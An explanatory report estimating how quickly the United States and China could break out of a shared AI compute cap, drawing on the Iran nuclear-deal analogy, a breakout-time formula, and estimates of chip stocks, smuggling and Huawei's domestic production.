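# How quickly could the United States and China break out of a shared AI compute cap?

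## What is breakout capacity, and what would a shared compute cap limit?

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power, or compute, that countries may use to build advanced artificial intelligence. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, have no such agreement as of December 2026, though researchers have drafted what one might look like. Anyone designing a cap has to consider that a country might later abandon it and train a forbidden AI model as fast as it can, which arms-control specialists call breakout. Breakout time is the time from when a country decides to break out until it finishes training the forbidden model. Breakout capacity is whatever determines that time: chips, the factories that make them, electric power, skilled people, and a government's authority to direct them. Even if a cap sets the same compute limit for both countries, it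 is unequal in an important sense if it leaves one three months from a forbidden model and the other a year away.

### Training, running and counting

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on a large body of text or other data, measure its errors, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce those errors, repeating the process many times. Developers usually begin with pre-training on broad data, then use post-training to shape the model for particular kinds of work. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, assumes such a run lasts two to nine months. Inference continues for as long as the model has users. Training and inference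 use the same chips, as Gan notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development. A country that holds chips to serve customers can therefore also use them for training.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the unit of computing work. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros).

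Chips differ a great deal in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, which is 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). A chip with half that speed counts as 0.5 H100e. A country's chip stock is the total it holds or controls at a given time. The conversion is rough. Two stocks of equal size in H100e could train the same model at noticeably different speeds, because the conversion ignores differences in memory, in the links between chips, and even in the operations themselves. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a forum post, gives the example of a FuriosaAI chip whose basic operation does more computation per unit of data than the same nominal FLOP on an ordinary graphics chip.

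### Making an AI chip

Production starts with chip design, which Nvidia dominates. A chip factory then makes the processor by projecting the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light and building it up layer by layer. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one finished chip, which is then tested and assembled into servers.

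Few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory and machines they require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced processors in AI chips at around 90 percent. It counts two or three dominant makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and only one maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, the Dutch company ASML. It also notes that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

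The production step with the least capacity limits how many chips a country can finish. But a country that had stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and unpackaged processors could package them into finished chips soon after breaking out, even if an agreement had kept the factories that make those parts closed for years.

### The one-year standard in the Iran deal

Breakout time became a negotiating target in the talks over Iran's nuclear program. In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, to restrict its uranium enrichment. USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), a transcript of a White House briefing, records that the president's minimum requirement was a one-year breakout time for ten years. Breakout time covered only the production of enough nuclear material for one bomb, not the additional time needed to build it. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits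 of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the usual threshold as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By that measure, Iran was two to three months from breakout before an interim deal in 2013, and about twelve months away under the 2015 limits.

The blog post *Coming Up Short* explains the one-year figure with simple arithmetic. The deal allowed Iran about 5,000 basic centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. One bomb requires about 1,000 kilograms of this material. If Iran kept its centrifuges running and added 340 more each month, it would have enough after seven months. Enriching it to weapons grade would take just under two more months, and rearranging the centrifuges would bring the total closer to a year.

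The post then repeats the calculation with Iran's later abilities, which let it add three times as many new centrifuges a month, each around six times as productive. Under the same starting limits, the total falls to four or five months. Even if Iran started with no centrifuges in operation and no enriched uranium, it would need only six or seven months. These calculations are deliberately crude and assume that Iran has the new machines on hand. They still illustrate that any cap on the equipment a country holds delays breakout less as the country gets better at adding equipment.

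The standard had other weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) points out that the one-year estimate assumed Iran would use declared sites, although the US government thought it more likely to use secret ones. Breakout time also measures capacity but not intent. After Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, estimates of its breakout time fell to between three and six months, yet the Arms Control Association found no sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb. The deal is effectively no longer in force.

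Nuclear technology and AI both depend on a scarce physical input that inspectors can count. For both, the time to breakout depends on the starting stock, the rate of new production and the time needed to rearrange equipment. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks the analogy between them is better than many people suppose. He thinks chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones because there is only one TSMC and one ASML.

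AI differs greatly from the nuclear case, though. Iran had never built a bomb when the 2015 deal was negotiated, but ordinary businesses and services already use AI chips, and a cap that started from zero would shut down those uses. AI models also help researchers build better AI models, which has no equivalent in uranium enrichment. Gan assumes, for illustration, that research on the same compute runs ten times as fast once AI surpasses top human experts as it did when AI could first automate machine-learning engineering. Finally, AI has no fixed threshold like the 25 kilograms of uranium. Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to produce a dangerous model, and the number falls as methods improve, by a factor of about three a year on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite.

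### Three kinds of cap

A run limit caps the total FLOP of any single training run but leaves each country free to own chips, build more and run existing models on them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) observes that such a limit would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that fit under it. A run limit also does little to lengthen breakout time, since the chips for a forbidden run would already be in place. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a commentary by a co-author of a proposal for a US–Chinese slowdown, describes compute built up during an agreement as "dry tinder" that would make a renewed race faster and more dangerous. It still argues that the two countries should keep building, provided they prepare in advance to destroy the extra compute if the deal fails.

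In Gan's illustrative model, both countries stop advancing their AI but their compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After both sides had complied honestly for two years, it would need 5.74 months, although the gap between their AI models would not have changed. The starting figures are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the exact numbers.

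A stock limit caps the number of chips, in H100e, that a country may hold. If it worked, it would stop the erosion that Gan describes. It is harder to check than a run limit in one respect, because inspectors must be confident that they have found nearly all the chips. It also lets factories stay open to replace worn-out chips, and a country that broke out could run those factories at full capacity and keep all the chips they made.

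A production halt bans the making of new AI chips. Each country keeps the chips it has when the halt begins, so any existing inequality remains. Stocks would then shrink, since AI chips typically last only a few years. How quickly a country could restart its factories depends on what happened to the machines and engineers during the halt. An agreement could combine all three kinds of cap, and the most detailed draft so far includes elements of each.

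### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote that draft, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a research nonprofit whose staff believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like present methods, and the draft's limits are correspondingly strict. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model.

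Any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100e, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The threshold is set at 16 to fit the run limits. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's rated speed, and achieving half that speed in practice, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so somebody with a small hidden cluster could do little harm in a reasonable time.

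The draft's core is a run limit, enforced by monitoring chips. It does not cap the number of chips a country may keep in monitored sites. Chip production would continue under inspection, though the agreement's governing council could restrict annual output, expressly to prevent countries from building up enough capacity for a rapid breakout. If inspectors could not keep track of new chips, a ban on all production would be a possible next step. The draft would also ban much research on AI methods, because better methods allow more capable AI within any given FLOP limit.

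These rules work far better against secret cheating than against open withdrawal. A monitored data center with 100,000 H100e, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, would pass the 10^24 limit in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that while AI chips still exist, breakout time could be too short for other countries to respond. If the parties had dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, they write, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The decade is a rough judgment, but breakout would clearly take much longer in that case. They still chose to let countries keep their chips, to preserve the benefits of existing AI and make agreement more likely, and they rely on inspection and the political will to enforce the rules. They also expect that gathering chips into known sites would make it easier for other countries to disable them. But it might also save time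 for a government that expelled the inspectors, since its chips would already be together.

A September 2026 proposal on an online forum would first choose a breakout time and then set the limits to match, as the negotiators did with Iran. Its author suggests at least two to three years between the best AI that the agreement permits and AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The author wants the true time to be at least one year, and the rest is a margin for error. Negotiators could trade one restriction against another, since a pause that permits a stronger model but fewer chips might give the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice the chips. The limits would tighten if someone leaked a more efficient training method. The author would start the pause by destroying the weights of some of the strongest existing models.

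This is a more sensible way to choose limits than picking a round number of FLOP, because it is based on what the parties care about. But it requires a calculation that nobody can yet do well. Estimates of Iran's breakout time varied by months even though the endpoint was a fixed quantity of uranium, and the endpoint here is an ability that no one can reliably predict from the size of a training run.

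### A formula for breakout time

The calculation becomes manageable if the finish line is a training run of a given size:

**breakout time = mobilization time + F / (N × s × u)**

Mobilization time is the time spent gathering chips, sites, staff and legal authority before training starts. It could be short if the chips are already in suitable data centers and the government only has to clear other work off them. Building new data centers takes much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a typical time of one to two years for a large data center, compared with 122 days for Colossus, which xAI built for more than 100,000 H100s. Finke reports that the fastest planned time for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months.

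F is the total FLOP of the forbidden run. A country that broke out would be unlikely to stop just above the legal limit, so F depends on how capable a model it wants and how efficiently it can train one. N is the number of chips, in H100e, that it can use for the run, which may be well below its chip stock if the chips are scattered or if hospitals and banks depend on them. The speed of one H100e, s, is 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. The last term, u, is the share of that speed achieved in practice. It falls short of 1 because chips break down and sit idle while they wait for data or for one another. Scher and colleagues call 50 percent realistic but optimistic.

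Suppose two countries each want to do a 10^27 FLOP training run, and both achieve 40 percent of their chips' rated speed. Country A can use 1,000,000 H100e and would train for 29 days. Country B can use 100,000 and would train for 293 days. If each needs 120 days to mobilize, A would take 149 days in total and B would take 413, so A's tenfold advantage in chips would make its breakout less than three times as fast. But if B's government can mobilize in 30 days while A needs a year for litigation and construction, B would finish first, in 323 days compared with 394 for A.

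The formula treats N as fixed, but factories can supply more chips during the run. Training then ends when cumulative FLOP reach F. If B added 20,000 H100e a month and could connect them immediately, its training time would fall from 9.6 months to about 6.

The result is best read as a minimum, because it assumes the country already knows how to train the model and succeeds on the first attempt. Adding chips speeds up a planned training run proportionally, but it speeds up research by less. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress.

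Under each kind of cap, equal limits can leave the two countries with unequal breakout times. A run limit fixes the largest legal run but does not limit N, so the country with more usable chips can train a forbidden model sooner, other things being equal. A production halt leaves each country's N where it was. An equal stock limit comes closest to parity because it gives both countries the same N on paper. With 500,000 H100e each, A and B would both need about 59 days for the run above. But if B reached only 20 percent of rated speed, it would need 117 days, and if it also had a method that required a third of the FLOP, it would need 39. Mobilization time would add to these totals, and it could differ between the countries even if their chip counts were equal.

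## How many AI chips does each country have?

The number of chips a country can use for a forbidden training run, N in the breakout formula, depends first on how many it has or can acquire. Researchers estimate those totals from customs records, company accounts, court cases and satellite images. They agree that the United States has most of the world's AI compute, but their estimates of China's share range from about 5 to 14 percent. The estimates differ mostly because some researchers count only the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, some count all the chips inside China, and others count every chip that Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad.

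### Location and ownership

According to the newest count, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI uses trade records to track the chips and adds an estimate of those China makes itself. The records give a fair picture of where chips go because almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the October release (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, so its average chip is a little over half as fast as the world average. This is partly because US export controls have kept faster models out.

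Another Epoch AI project counts chips by owner, wherever the chips are. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. This figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and it covers only three suppliers to China: Nvidia, its American rival AMD, and Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips.

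Counting smuggled chips brings the two percentages closer together. The world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e, so China's 5 percent is roughly a million. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought another 660,000 into China by then. Adding those would raise China's share to 8 or 9 percent, near the customs figure.

Analysts can also count data centers instead of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled data on more than 500 large systems worldwide from public sources. This method works less well for China, where companies and local governments disclose less. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on such clusters and treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

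### China's total, step by step

The most detailed public count of China's compute is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The count adds up chips from four sources, for a total of 2.8 million H100e.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
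| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk gives the overall range as a 90 percent confidence range. Its low and high ends match the sums of the low and high ends of the four estimates, which makes it too wide unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. But the ranges can't account for mistakes in the method, and ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

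Legal purchases are the most certain part of the estimate for China, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022. Over the following year it bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia designed with slower links between chips to comply with the rules. It then bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, a much weaker chip, before April 2025. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e), but together they make up almost half of the legal total. AMD's chips add about 22,000 H100e.

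Huawei accounts for most of the computing power from Chinese-made chips. Its 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips come to about 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold 470,000 chips, but they are slow and add only 70,500 H100e. The search company Baidu and the chip makers Cambricon and Hygon each add between 25,000 and 45,000 H100e, and five smaller firms bring the total to 904,000. The unit counts come largely from company reports, but the conversion to H100e is less certain, especially for Huawei.

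Rented compute is the largest item and the weakest estimate. ChinaTalk estimated a plausible range for each known project, the most important of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle. It then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects. These chips are in other countries, and China might lose access to them in a breakout. Without them, China's stock is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent of the world total, which is again close to Epoch AI's customs figure.

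Two other estimates give these numbers some support. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backward from the compute needed to train and serve China's models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished. A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, but only half as much if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

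The size of the American advantage therefore depends on how it is defined. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. The customs shares give about seven to one. Comparing the compute located in the United States with all the compute ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies can use gives about five to one. All of these ratios are large, but none is precise enough to write into a treaty.

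These estimates also go out of date quickly. Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips inside China. China's stock has grown too. In newer sales figures, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, which would add about 195,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's total.

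### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

The number of smuggled chips is the largest unknown in counting the AI chips inside China. Much of the research on smuggling draws on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Its central estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000.

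ChinaTalk used that number for 2024, counting each chip as one H100e. For 2025 it ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from a plausible range. The median result was 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk had raised this estimate by almost a third, from 240,000, after US prosecutors alleged that people at Supermicro, a server maker, had plotted to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

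Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the same quantity in two ways. On the export side, its researchers added up the public allegations of chips diverted in 2024 and 2025, which total almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of this: Supermicro, with about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seems to have imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centers contain. The researchers discounted allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled the figure up to account for undetected smuggling. They guessed, partly by comparison with tax evasion, that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The result was about 530,000 H100e.

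On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of gray-market vendors that journalists had found by the number of chips a vendor might sell in a year. For 2024, they assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. They added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own shipments and reached about 700,000 chips. Combining the two estimates gives a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly as much compute as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

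Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree more about the kind of chips smuggled than about the number (about 466,000 and 378,000, respectively). Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, such as the B200, which counts as 2.5 H100e. Because chips differ in this way, the figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips that *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites is not equivalent to ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e. The rough agreement between all these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from CNAS.

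Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China records where its imports were made, or at least where they came from, and the exporting country records where it sent them, so a large mismatch can reveal goods that were routed through another country. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

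The latest figures are much higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data center needs roughly twice that per chip, so this would be about 1.1 million H100s. The total in H100e would be higher if many of the chips are Blackwells. The article also finds about $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, that would be around 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for the previous two years combined.

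These figures are uncertain. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, and the main evidence that these were AI servers is their average price of $350,000 to $450,000. The gigawatt figure comes from the firm's private data. But an increase is plausible, and it suggests that estimates ending in 2025 are now too low.

Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, but it had let in some H200s, and several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, as the American think tank IFP explains, so the stored chips equal about 600,000 H100e, a third of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China. Although an estimate of Chinese holdings might reasonably exclude these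 chips, an estimate of breakout time should probably include them, because Beijing could end its import restrictions in a day.

### How concentrated are the chips?

A million chips in one place are more useful for a breakout than the same number spread across a thousand sites, because chips constantly exchange results during training, and links between distant sites are far slower than links within a building. A government could move the chips, but that would add to mobilization time.

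A few companies own most American compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, nearly three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. These figures count chips by owner, so they include chips that the five companies keep abroad and chips that they rent to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, much of it from these five companies.

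The difference between single sites is even larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They bought satellite images, counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, and estimated how much computing equipment those units could cool. Moving fans and what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower suggested which buildings were running. From Huawei's sales over time, they inferred that the site held about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, which together equal 81,000 H100e (90 percent range: 36,000 to 141,000).

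The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has around 1.1 million H100e, about 14 times as much as Horinger. If both sites reached 40 percent of their rated speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 26 days at Colossus 2 and almost exactly a year at Horinger. The same run would take 16 days on all the chips inside China if they could somehow work as one cluster, so China's ability to bring chips together may matter as much as the number it owns.

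Horinger holds about 11 percent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at another site in the region. American sites are growing faster. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data center has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024.

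Smuggled chips are probably among the most scattered. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Chips from the big diversion cases may have gone into larger clusters, but Nvidia would not service those clusters.

### What H100e leaves out

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk base their H100e conversions on 8-bit rather than 16-bit speed. Most modern chips gain about as much speed from 8-bit as the H100 does, so the choice usually makes little difference. But they count a chip with no 8-bit mode at its 16-bit speed, so it can score half as much as a chip that is equally fast at 16 bits.

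Measuring chips in H100e can be misleading, as Nvidia's H20 shows. The H20 has little arithmetic power but very fast memory. It counts as 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory while doing fairly little arithmetic on each. Training is limited by arithmetic instead, because it processes a great deal of data each time the weights are read. A stock limit written in H100e would count China's 1.5 million H20s as about 224,000 H100e, which would greatly understate how many copies of a finished model they could run. The H20s might also help in a breakout more than their rating implies, because some post-training consists largely of having the model generate answers and then scoring them.

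The same problem affects comparisons over time. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's rated compute grew 2.6 times in a single year, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, as measured by a new index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Ratings may overstate the performance of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that operations per second are only half of a fair comparison, because AI work also involves moving huge amounts of data. The 0.76 H100e figure for the 910C comes from Huawei's own disclosures, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well the chips and their software perform in practice. Poor software would lower u, the share of rated speed achieved, in the breakout formula.

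Finally, counting chips sold can overstate how many are in operation. ChinaTalk makes no deduction for chips that have burned out. The oldest chips are the most likely to have failed, but the A100s that China bought before October 2022 amount to only about 62,000 H100e, so losing all of them would hardly change the total. Failures among smuggled chips could matter more, since it is unclear how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair them. Epoch AI also generally counts a chip when its maker records the sale, which can be months before a data center switches it on.

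## How quickly could China's own factories add chips?

China could draw on its own chip factories after leaving a cap, even if every foreign supplier stopped selling to it. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a model of this domestic production, with Huawei standing in for the whole Chinese industry. Its central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equal to about 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

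Huawei's output works out to about 73,000 H100e a month. But much of this year's production uses foreign memory, which comes mostly from a stockpile that is running out.

### Where the memory comes from

Epoch AI estimated each supply of memory separately and worked out how many chips each could support. Huawei's older 910C chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The new Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR seems to use something closer to the low-power memory in phones. That memory is slower, but China can make it in large quantities.

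| Memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

The last column is a rough conversion from each chip's rated speed, so its total differs slightly from Epoch AI's. On these figures, foreign HBM supports about two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026, and Chinese HBM supports about a seventh.

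The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. A 910C takes eight stacks and the older 910B takes four, and one in five packaging attempts fails. By the end of 2025, Huawei's production would have needed about 7.6 million stacks, leaving enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled during 2025 met some of that need, which left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

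The smuggling estimates are the weakest part of the model. Two distributors of Samsung memory allegedly sell restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI assumed that any revenue above their usual level came from smuggled HBM, and converted it to a quantity of memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the resulting estimate speculative.

Most Chinese HBM comes from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, and a little comes from a smaller firm, XMC. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the number of wafers CXMT starts each month for HBM, which was about 5,000 at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects it to reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 by 2028. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each level only at the end of the year, and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of 2026 output of AI chips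 with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. If CXMT expanded early in the year, the true figure could be much higher.

### Processors from an older process

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's processors without the most advanced lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Epoch AI expects a gap of roughly that size to last until 2030.

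SMIC's chips are also more often defective. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that less than half of them worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC on a process of the same class. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, which probably explains why Huawei built the 950 from two pieces of about 400 square millimeters each, while its predecessor, the 910C, has two of about 665. As a result, the 950 has only two-thirds of the 910C's rated speed.

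Huawei's 910C was a poor guide to what China could make by itself. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the 910B and 910C processors.

Memory still seems to be the tighter limit. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025, enough for about 750,000 910Cs, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will remain the limit through 2028. If SMIC's output or packaging capacity turned out to limit production more, Epoch's projections would be upper bounds.

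### Output in 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI projects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. That is about eight times the comparable figure for 2026, which is about 120,000. Huawei's 2026 total of 880,000 is higher because it includes chips made with smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR, which the 2028 figure excludes.

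The projection depends on CXMT meeting SemiAnalysis's forecast and on Huawei getting 65 percent of its HBM in 2028, down from 75 percent in 2026, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also depends on Nvidia's progress. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Its lead in total computing power would therefore shrink only from about 200-fold to 100-fold.

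Under deliberately optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that China could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, only 12 to 18 percent of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million memory wafers a month, well above one outside estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will make only its planned Ascend 980, and that this chip will be eight times as fast as the 950DT with less than three times as much memory. Huawei has not published the 980's specifications, and Epoch AI describes the calculation as one scenario.

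Smuggling would have to reach a very large scale to change the comparison. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Other Chinese designers add modestly to these totals. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute production at about 80 percent, which would make the national total for 2026 roughly 1.1 million H100e. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) reports that Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025. Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025, and Biren has disclosed just over 10,000 in use. These companies' chips use different software and links, so a developer can't easily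 combine them with Huawei's in a single training run. But a developer could use them for experiments and for serving customers, which would free Huawei's chips for the main run.

### Can Chinese chips train a frontier model?

The best-known attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips was DeepSeek's R2. Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI reports that they still could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Developers have long complained that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented.

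A later attempt seems to have succeeded. The delivery company Meituan reported in 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its weights at a time, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A standard estimate of training compute is six times the active weights times the tokens, which gives about 10^25 FLOP. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, so they were probably Huawei 910Bs or something similar. If so, the run would have taken about 33 days.

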